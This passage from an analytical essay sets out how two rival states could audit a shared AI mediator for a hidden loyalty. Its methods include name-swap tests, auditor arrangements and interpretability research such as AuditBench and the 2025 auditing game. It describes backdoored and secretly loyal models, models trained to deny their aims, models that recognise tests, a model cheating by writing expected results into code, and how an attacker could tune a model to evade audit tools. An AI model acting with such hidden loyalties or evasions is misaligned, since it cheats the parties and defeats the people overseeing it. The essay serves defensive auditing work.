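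A more awkward problem is that the mediator might recognise the test and behave differently, because A really is upstream and a file that puts B there is obviously invented. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of the dangers of its models, lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Testers can add a version that keeps the real geography but calls the parties State 1 and State 2. If the upstream state gets 46 units as A and 44 as State 1, the name is still affecting the proposal.

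### When a gap may be justified

Real parties differ in law, history and need, and a mediator that ignored those differences would be a bad one. Suppose an old treaty gives A, but not B, a right to some of the water, and B has more people. Testers can exchange these features one at a time:

| What the testers exchange | Upstream share afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | none |
| Names | 44 | 2 |
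| Names and treaty rights | 39 | 7 |
| Names, treaty rights and populations | 51 | −5 |

In this example, the name accounts for 2 units and the treaty for 5 more. Exchanging the populations then moves the result 12 units the other way, because the upstream state now has B's larger population. A tester who exchanged everything at once would see only a 5-unit gap against A and might conclude that the mediator favoured B. The 2 units that depend on the name alone are favouritism under almost any standard. Whether the treaty should be worth 5 units is a legal question for the joint panel, not the testers.

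A party's name can also affect the mediator's proposals because of that party's history. If A broke an agreement 20 years ago, the mediator may propose stricter inspections whenever A is a party, as an experienced human mediator might. A and B can make such cases easier to judge by listing in the case file every fact the mediator is allowed to consider, and treating any further effect of the name as favouritism. They will argue about what belongs in the file, but they can do so before the test rather than after it.

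Stray discusses a similar difficulty with measuring persuasion. In an early 2024 experiment, conversations with several language models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. Stray argues that the shift would show bias if the models had left out important facts, but not if they had made better arguments. The size of a swap gap does not show its cause either, so testers also need to read the explanations behind the proposals.

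### What tests of published models have found

Researchers have already run large swap tests on foreign policy. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Specialists wrote the scenarios for an unnamed Actor A and Actor B, and the researchers then inserted different real countries, which produced 66,473 questions. For each question, the model had to choose between two or three courses of action, such as holding back, threatening force or using it.

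All seven models showed some bias by country. They often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. According to WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, while Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini favoured escalation up to 45% of the time.

A developer's nationality is a poor guide to these leanings. The more escalatory group included both Qwen2, which is Chinese, and Gemini, which is American. The American models did not reserve their most cautious advice for the United States. Models from the same developer can also differ. Of the two Llama models, only the smaller was significantly more escalatory than most of the other models.

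Jensen and colleagues point out that their scenarios have no correct answers. The country swaps show that a model treats Russia and Britain differently, but not which of them it treats properly, and there might be defensible reasons for giving them different advice. The study also tested models from 2024 on advising one government, whereas a mediator proposes terms to two. A and B therefore cannot look up their base model's leaning in the study.

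They can still copy the method. Jensen and colleagues did not publish the complete set of questions, because developers might train later models on it and spoil the test. A and B should likewise keep their test disputes away from anyone who could still change the training data. They should also exchange fingerprints of the disputes before the mediator exists, so that nobody can drop inconvenient ones afterwards.

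A swap test does not measure competence. When staff at the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked one model about deterrence in the Arctic, its answer treated "deterrence" as policing and described arresting people for throwing snowballs. A mediator that misunderstood both states this badly could pass every swap test.

### Favouritism that seldom appears

If the mediator favours A in every dispute, 100 disputes will probably reveal it. Favouritism that appears in only one prompt in 10,000 takes far longer to find. The chance of missing it in $n$ independent prompts is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^n$. To bring that chance down to 5%, testers need

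$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000.$$

The number of prompts needed to find a behaviour is roughly three divided by the rate at which it appears. Behaviour that appears once in 1,000 prompts takes about 3,000 prompts to find, and behaviour that appears once in a million takes about three million.

Computing power is not the main obstacle to a test with 30,000 prompts. Each prompt needs two versions, so the mediator must produce 60,000 answers. If each answer takes 5,000 tokens of reading and writing, a model with 70 billion weights needs about $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, 1.5 times as many as the fine-tuning. Three other problems make 30,000 too optimistic.

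- **The prompts may not be independent.** Testers could reach 30,000 by rewording 300 disputes 100 times each. If the behaviour depends on the dispute and not the wording, they have really tested only 300 cases and have a 3% chance of finding it. Jensen and colleagues' questions average about 166 versions of each scenario, which is a good way to compare countries but a much weaker way to search for rare behaviour.
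- **Testers may see the behaviour and not recognise it.** Honest differences in the example above have a standard deviation of 2.5 units, so a single tilt of two units looks ordinary. If testers investigate only differences larger than three standard deviations, they will usually miss the tilt and still have about 80 false alarms to check.
- **The talks are not a random sample of prompts.** If someone planted the behaviour, they can choose a trigger that hardly ever appears in tests and then use it in the talks. A could mention the right reservoir in its opening statement.

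The last problem is the most serious. After 30,000 clean tests, B can be fairly confident that favouritism appears in fewer than one in 10,000 prompts of the kind the testers wrote, but the rate could be higher in the talks, where the prompts may differ. If the favouritism depends on a trigger as hard to guess as a long password, no practical number of test questions would help.

### When the likely beneficiary is known

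Testers of the mediator have two obvious suspects, the opposing parties, while testers of a general-purpose model have to consider every government, company and politician that might want to corrupt it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than some other hidden faults because they serve a specific actor, which gives defenders somewhere to start.

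Suppose B's officials list the 500 conditions under which A would most want help, such as a proposal that names a particular reservoir or contains a clause about drought. Testing each condition 60 times takes the same 30,000 pairs of prompts as the random search. If the real trigger is on the list, testers will see it 60 times instead of about three. The margin of error for that condition falls from 2.9 units to about 0.6, so a four-unit gap, or two units per proposal, is easy to notice. About 25 harmless conditions will also look suspicious by chance, but testers can quickly retest those. If any of 200 actors might benefit, and each has its own list of 500 conditions, the same search would take six million pairs.

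Each state's list would reveal what its intelligence service thinks the other wants, so each should give its list to the testers in confidence. The lists should also cover third parties, including the state that buys A's electricity and the developer of the base model. The paper on secret loyalties mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Testers working from lists that named only governments would not have looked for that.

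Lamerton and Roger found that question-and-answer audits seldom expose a planted loyalty, even when auditors know whom it serves, but that monitoring the training data did flag planted examples. Auditors of the mediator should therefore start with the 100,000 training examples and use what they find to choose their questions. They can do this because A and B agreed on the data and can prove that the training used it. An auditor who receives only the finished model has to start by questioning it, which is the weaker method.

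### Appointing the auditors

The 1997 watercourses convention has a procedure for settling disputed facts about a river, and A and B could adapt it to their mediator. Each state nominates one member of a commission, and the two members choose a chair who is a national of neither state. If the members can't agree on a chair within three months, either state may ask the United Nations Secretary-General to appoint one. The states must give the commission the information it needs, and they share its costs equally.

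The convention's commission adopts its report by majority vote. This would suit A and B less well, because if their nominees always disagreed, the chair would decide everything, and anyone who wanted to corrupt the audit would need to bribe only the chair. Requiring all three auditors to approve the mediator would be better. B's auditor could then block approval for no good reason, but this adds little to B's power, because B can already walk out of a mediation. When the auditors disagree, each should publish reasons and let the two governments decide whether to continue.

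Good candidates will be scarce. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators must be experts in assessing advanced models, including how evaluations go wrong, and must be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company. Few people have that expertise without having worked for an AI company or a government. A and B may have to accept a chair who understands mediation or arms control better than AI, and give the chair a technical staff.

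#### Payment

Auditors who depend on one side for money have a reason to please it. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator to work inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither existed yet.

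A and B can easily create a pooled fund, since there are only two of them. Each should pay half the fee to a neutral bank before the audit starts, and the fee should not depend on the findings. They should also bar all three auditors from working for either government for some years afterwards. Otherwise A, the richer state, could offer the chair a well-paid job later.

#### Access and publication

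The terms of an audit can vary a lot, as they have in recent agreements between Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording after the company commented, but did not change its conclusions.

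That same month, Anthropic gave a METR team much wider access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

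| | METR's October review | METR's team inside Anthropic | A suitable arrangement for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Anthropic | Anthropic | Each state names one auditor, and those two choose the chair |
| Access | The internal risk report | Close to that of the company's risk staff | Data, weights, code and replay records |
| Control over publication | Veto and redaction | Redaction in listed categories | Redaction of listed secrets |

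A and B need to redact parts of the auditors' reports, because the auditors will see confidential studies and both states' lists of suspicions. The auditors should work in the locked room and leave their notes there. But if either state could suppress a finding, the other could not tell whether the auditors had found nothing or a finding had been removed. The treaty should list which secrets a state may remove from a report, and let any auditor say that something is missing and whether it affected the conclusion. METR had such a right for its November review of another part of Anthropic's report.

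Each auditor should also be free to publish a dissent. A government may press its nominee to dissent regardless of the evidence, but A and B can limit the damage by requiring evidence that others can check. An auditor who alleges favouritism should publish the two versions of the dispute, the random seed and the fingerprint of the weights, or share them with the other auditors in confidence. Auditors should also make it visible when they change their minds. When METR (2026) revised its review of an earlier Anthropic report, it kept both versions public and added an appendix on the differences.

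#### The White House accord

Outside auditing of AI companies is becoming more common, but its rules are still loose. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

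The accord originally set no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have to hire them a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may start work without a standard to audit against.

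Each company hires its own auditor, which might be tolerable when the main aim is to improve the company's safety practices. It would not work for A and B, because if A alone hired the auditor, B would take a favourable report mostly as evidence that A had picked a sympathetic one. Their treaty should settle who appoints the auditors, what they may see and when they must report. The fairness standard should be in place before the auditors begin.

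### What an outside review can conclude

Auditors can reach a favourable conclusion without relying on evidence of good behaviour. In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on trust in the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

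An outsider with limited access was therefore able to check an argument, find that its conclusion depended on a different premise than readers might assume, and correct the public impression of the monitoring. The outsider could not establish that the models were aligned.

Auditors could not rule out favouritism by showing that the mediator has limited capabilities. A model must be very capable to cause a catastrophe, but it needs hardly any skill to give A two extra units of water. B would still have some protection because it can refuse a bad proposal. The auditors could therefore truthfully report that a biased mediator would do limited harm, but B's ministers might mistake that for a finding that the mediator was neutral. The audit report should state separately what the auditors found about the mediator's behaviour and what they assume about its consequences.

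Planted misalignment is closer to A's and B's main worry. Anthropic's report argues that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, but according to its contents page, this argument takes up less than a page in a chapter of about 60 pages. A company that controls its own training can perhaps treat sabotage as a side issue. For A and B it is the main issue, so they should not assume that an auditor experienced with AI companies has spent much time looking for it.

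Better access helps, but two competent groups with much the same information can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. A and B can avoid some of this disagreement by defining their threshold as a number, such as a swap gap of one unit on a fixed set of disputes.

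### Whether auditors only move the problem

A sceptic will say that instead of worrying about whether the mediator is biased, B must now worry about whether to trust the auditors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

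A and B can meet much of this criticism by each nominating one of the three auditors, with the third serving as chair. Neither state could then dismiss all three, and B would not have to trust A's nominee. Suppose A's auditor finds a flaw that hurts B and says nothing. If B's auditor has a 60% chance of finding the flaw and the chair has a 50% chance, both will miss it 20% of the time, provided they search in different ways. B's main protection is the auditor it chose. B depends on the chair more for flaws that help a third party, because neither nominee has a special reason to look for them.

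B also needs less trust in the auditors when they report a flaw than when they report none. If the chair says that A's name gains it two units in a drought, A can run the same disputes on its own copy of the mediator, with the same seeds, and get the same answers, so the chair's honesty hardly matters. But if the chair reports 30,000 clean tests, A and B can repeat them and still not know whether better tests would have found something. They have to rely on the auditors' skill and effort, which neither state can fully check.

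Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values outside evaluators but thinks that much of the talk about verification and auditing is premature. Even auditors whom everyone trusted would struggle, because AI companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass.

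A and B are better placed on the first point because their claims can be precise. There is a definite answer to whether the operator used the agreed data, and to whether the swap gap on 400 named disputes exceeds one unit. A and B are no better placed to determine whether the mediator has a loyalty that none of the tests triggered. Three honest auditors with full access could disagree about that and have no recognised method for proving each other wrong.

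## Looking inside the model for hidden loyalties

Questioning the mediator reveals a hidden loyalty only if one of the questions happens to trigger it, but the loyalty is in the weights whatever the tester asks. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gives this as a reason to examine weights directly, but adds that it doesn't prove that examining them works better than testing.

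A and B each have the weights, so they can also inspect the mediator's intermediate calculations. The mediator turns each token it reads into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and revises the list in each layer. The final list determines which token it writes next. Activations can carry information that never appears in the answer. For instance, they might encode that a proposal names A's reservoir, while the mediator's written explanation mentions only rainfall.

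### How the tools work

Most tools for reading activations rely on the widely believed hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation lies in that direction.

| Tool | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from examples that people have labelled | Finds the weighted sum that best separates the labels | A score for any new activation |
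| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | Rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary | The active entries and their strengths |
| Steering | A direction and a prompt | Adds the direction to the activations while the model writes | A changed answer |
| Activation oracle | An activation and a question in words | Gives both to a language model trained to answer such questions | An answer in words |
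| Comparison with the base model | One text, read by both models | Subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's | The direction in which training moved the model |

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. They average (3, 1) when the mediator reads an argument it later accepts, and (1, 1) when it reads one it later rejects. The difference is (2, 0), so a probe can use the first number and ignore the second. B could then check whether the probe scores the same argument higher when it comes from A. But a probe needs labelled examples, which don't exist for a loyalty that hasn't been discovered.

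Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without labels, using a large number of activations. They then infer what each dictionary entry represents from the texts that activate it most. The name they give an entry is therefore an interpretation, and two people may choose different names.

Steering can test whether a direction in the mediator's activations affects its decisions. If engineers subtract a direction associated with A and the mediator then gives A less water, that direction was affecting the outcome.

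An activation oracle gives the most readable results. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a copy of the model under examination, fine-tuned on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said. When asked about an unknown loyalty, the oracle may give a fluent but wrong answer.

### What the fine-tuning changed about each state

Comparison with the base model suits A and B well, because they have both models and know what the training was supposed to do. They could write $n$ passages about a river and make two versions of each, $t_i^A$ about a state called A and $t_i^B$ about a state called B. Let $h_0(t)$ be the base model's average activation when it reads a text, and $h_M(t)$ the mediator's. Then they compute

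$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(h_M(t_i^A) - h_0(t_i^A)\big) - \big(h_M(t_i^B) - h_0(t_i^B)\big)\Big].$$

Most of what the fine-tuning taught, such as how to draft a proposal, affects both versions about equally and cancels out, leaving in $D$ the change that depends on the state's name.

As an example, suppose a probe measures how strongly each model represents the idea that the state in the passage deserves a concession:

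| | Passage names A | Passage names B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mediator | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Change | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The fine-tuning strengthened this idea for both states, but by 0.5 more for A. Auditors could pass $D$ to an activation oracle to learn more about it, or subtract it from the mediator's activations and repeat the swap test. If the gap then shrinks from two units to zero, $D$ was causing it.

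A difference between the two models could be legitimate, since the approved examples may have taught the mediator about A's treaty rights. A leaning that both models share does not show up in $D$, so auditors should also look at the mediator's own scores.

There is some evidence that such comparisons work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

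Bulut compared the weights without running text through either model. A script lists, on one page, the tokens the fine-tuning affected most. A language model then compares this page with a brief on what the training was meant to change. A and B could use the training specification as the brief. In the main test, a secret phrase made backdoored code-writing models send web requests to a different address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief listed the new address as intended, the reviewing model flagged only one of the 47.

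But the method found none of 48 backdoors planted by low-rank adaptation, and it never detected a backdoor that changed a single character. The same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 when given a comparison of the tokens the two models were likely to write, so running the models worked at least as well. The main test used models with 270 million weights and a backdoor that substituted one conspicuous word for another. A mediator might take two units of water from B without using any unusual words.

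### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test of whether people could find a planted objective. One group of researchers invented 52 errors that grading models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to believe that grading models make these errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which showed that it had learned the general aim of doing whatever grading models would score highly. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

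Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated, with varying access to the model and its data. After an initial period, each team received one example of the strange behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed.

The teams talked to the model, asked it to rate its own personality, and wrote the first words of its answers to try to get it to reveal a secret. The fastest success came from one researcher, who took 90 minutes. He or she gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched through the sparse autoencoder features that became active. One feature led to the training documents about grading errors.

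Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence worked just as well, so the result is weak evidence that the autoencoder can extract information the model does not reveal in its answers. The autoencoder did better than the search when the researchers started from a symptom, such as an omelette recipe that contained chocolate. Searching the data for the recipe turned up only more recipes. Among the entries active while the model wrote the recipe, the researchers found some about grading errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

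With only four teams, the game can't show how much each kind of access helps. A small set of documents also explained everything about the game's model, which may not be true of a real mediator. The game does support the advice that auditors of the mediator should begin with the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated investigator later given the same challenge won 42% of the time.

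### AuditBench

A single planted objective gives little basis for comparing tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. Then they trained the model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers alone or by also penalising confessions. All 56 models start from Llama 3.3 70B, which is about the size of model that A and B might use.

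An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
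| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. One has the model continue a plain text, another has it write the user's next message, and the third has it finish an answer that begins with chosen words. For each tool, a second AI model generates up to 100 varied prompts. Without the second model's help, the techniques were no better than chat.

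White-box tools helped noticeably with only one of the four training methods:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitating evasive answers | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing as well | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Penalties for confessing as well | −3.8 points |

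On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and received penalties, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

One of the 14 behaviours is a geopolitical loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. In their post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out, which leaves the investigator with nothing to identify. The researchers also used it, along with five other behaviours, while developing their tools, so finding it would be weaker evidence that the tools can find loyalties the developers had never seen.

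Another behaviour resembles favouritism by a mediator. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models that had learned only to imitate evasive answers. B could likewise have the mediator write the opening statements of imaginary parties. If A's dam authority kept appearing for no obvious reason, B could then test whether the mediator favours the authority.

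### Why evidence may not lead to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without improving the investigator's results. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. For example, in two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the investigator never tried it.

Other tools misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these confessions. B's engineers could easily make the same mistake, with much worse consequences. A steered mediator might write "I secretly favour A" in one test and "I secretly favour B" with equal conviction in the next.

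Even good evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder produced entries about the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a strong clue. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating, though someone who already suspected it would have recognised the clue at once.

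The states' lists of suspicions would help here. If an autoencoder produces an entry about reservoir maintenance, an auditor with B's list can go straight to the clauses about reservoirs. But the auditor might also take every entry about reservoirs as evidence of interference by A, so each suspicion needs a test that could prove it wrong.

### Newer tools

Several tools published later in 2026 make the picture more favourable to white-box methods. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained one add-on to make all the copies report them. On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. (The lead may be smaller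 than this suggests, because AuditBench's current figure for its best black-box tool is 58.0%.)

The add-on also reports behaviours that don't exist, particularly in a model that has none of the behaviours the add-on was trained to report. When researchers planted a behaviour after training the add-on, 22% to 26% of its reports were correct, compared with 8% to 10% when the behaviour was already in the model they started from. The add-on would therefore give A and B less help with a loyalty in the base model, which is also the kind they can't rule out by replaying their own training.

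Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested these add-ons on seven hidden behaviours and found success rates anywhere from zero to 100%. Where an add-on failed, more than 95% of its reports described a wrong behaviour. Their alternative uses the fine-tuning data of the model under examination:

1. Run the model on its training examples and on ordinary text, and subtract the average activations to find the direction that the training data brings out.
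2. Train an add-on that keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself.
3. Ask whether there is anything unusual about how it responds.

This method produced some correct reports for all seven behaviours and about half as many false ones. It needs the complete model and its training data, which A and B have but most outside auditors don't.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do not need known answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigators with this tool outperformed others on an auditing test and could succeed without the training data. In the 2025 game, the team without the data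 failed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims in the descriptions but found that longer training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

Other researchers have trained language models to read weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a reader trained only on models with harmless defects and no backdoors. Given one clean model and one backdoored model, it would rank the backdoored one as more suspicious about 93% of the time for one type of backdoor and 81% across a wider range. But the method becomes impractical beyond a few million weights, and the mediator may have 70 billion.

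### Against a state's best effort

These results come from behaviours that researchers planted for other researchers to find. A state that wanted to corrupt the mediator could work much harder to hide a loyalty. It could buy or copy the published tools, train a loyal model, run the tools on it, and keep adjusting the training until they found nothing. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method, and the AuditBench models were trained to resist questioning but not white-box tools.

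That last point makes the AuditBench results more worrying. Training against confession should have given white-box tools an advantage, since it targeted only what the model would say. In the forum discussion of *AuditBench*, one commenter was surprised that white-box tools still did not outperform other tools and saw this as serious evidence against using them for auditing. Another replied that the result is mainly evidence against the current tools, because researchers have tried only a small part of what white-box access allows. Newer tools seem to support the second view, but none has been tested against an opponent with a state's resources.

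Narrow fine-tuning may also leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models could be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. If a developer had spread a loyalty through years of pretraining data, auditors might not find a single direction that represents it.

A and B also can't use AuditBench to estimate how often a tool would wrongly flag a mediator that has no hidden loyalty, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. The investigator assumes that such a behaviour exists and makes ten guesses at what it is, and both practices would be dangerous in a real dispute. An investigator told to find A's influence will probably name ten candidates even if A had no influence.

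Some differences favour A and B, who could use a far stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 and can prove which data the fine-tuning used. Lamerton and Roger found that questioning a model seldom exposes a narrow loyalty, so A and B have good reason to use white-box tools as well, even imperfect ones.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Better tools can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient method can find certain planted behaviours, even with full access to the model. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A bank might use one to accept or reject loan applications. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in the classifier and keep a secret key. Anyone with the key can then get the decision they want by making a tiny change to an application,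 perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

The paper has two main results:

| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of simple network built on random features |
| What the inspector has | The ability to question the original and the altered model | The weights, training data and random numbers |
| What the inspector can't do | Find a single input on which the two models differ | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
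| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems, about lattices or about patterns hidden in random data, have no efficient solution |

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved the assumptions, but cryptographers rely on similar ones to protect communications.

In the white-box result, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so fingerprints of the data and code would match. Publishing the random numbers afterwards would not help, because no efficient test can tell them from honest ones. The inspector has to prevent the trainer from choosing them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest generating them jointly as one remedy. A and B did this when they drew their random seed together, and replay confirms that the operator used it. But the developer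 of the base model chose its own random numbers years earlier, and nothing A and B do during fine-tuning can check those.

The theorem does not show that every real model can hide a loyalty. The white-box proof covers two simple kinds of network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. Nobody has proved the same for a language model trained in the usual way. The black-box proof covers any classifier but assumes that the inspector can't look inside. Both proofs assume a trainer who was free to tamper, which replay is meant to prevent.

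The proofs also imply that an undetectable backdoor must almost never act on ordinary inputs, since otherwise testers would notice. They would notice a mediator that favoured A in every drought, but might miss one that favoured A only when the last decimals of A's river measurements contained a secret code. A and B could defend against this trick by rounding every measurement before the mediator reads it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence that adds random noise to inputs, but warn that an attacker who knows about it can choose a code that still works.

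*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result about backdoors planted through training data. If an attacker can teach a model to recognise new triggers through ordinary training on examples labelled as triggers or harmless, somebody else with equally many labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training. So the rule can't be secret in the way that a cryptographic key is. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

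Kaneko's result is about working out a trigger rule from examples, and B would have no examples until it had caught the mediator misbehaving. The proof also does not cover random numbers chosen by the attacker, direct changes to the weights, or training texts optimised to carry a secret. Joint seeds and replay deal with the first two for the fine-tuning. A could still submit optimised texts if it can submit whatever it likes, which is another reason to draw examples at random from a public archive.

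### When A's and B's tools disagree

Each state should use its own tools. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned language model, so B has as much reason to distrust an oracle built by A as a mediator built by A. Somebody could have trained the oracle to describe everything accurately except the loyalty. Even an oracle built in good faith may inherit a loyalty, because it starts as a copy of the model it examines.

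The states should keep their best tools secret until both have signed the fingerprint of the finished mediator. If A had B's tools before then, it could use them to choose training examples that they would miss. Once both have signed, the weights can't change, so B can safely show A how it reached a finding. The states should also exchange fingerprints of their tools before training, so that neither can later build a tool to produce the finding it wants.

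Suppose B's oracle indicates that the mediator treats a drought as A's emergency, while A's autoencoder shows nothing unusual. A can first rerun B's tool on the same weights and text. If the outputs differ, one side has made a mistake or lied about its output, and engineers can find out which. If they match, the states still have to agree on what the output means. B might call a dictionary entry "deference to A" while A calls it "respect for treaties", and both names might fit the texts that activate it.

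B can often avoid this argument by turning the reading into a prediction about behaviour. For example, B could predict that in drought disputes the upstream state will receive at least two more units when that state is called A. The auditors then write 100 new drought disputes and run the swap test. If the prediction holds, A no longer has to trust B's oracle, because the proposals show the favouritism. Removing the suspected direction and repeating the test would give further evidence of the cause.

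If the prediction fails, B's tool may have raised a false alarm, or B may have guessed the wrong trigger. The states can judge which is more likely if they know how often the tool makes mistakes. To measure this, the auditors could train 40 practice mediators from the same base model, plant loyalties in half of them, and commit to the answer key by publishing its fingerprint. Each state would then run its tools on all 40 without knowing which ones had planted loyalties.

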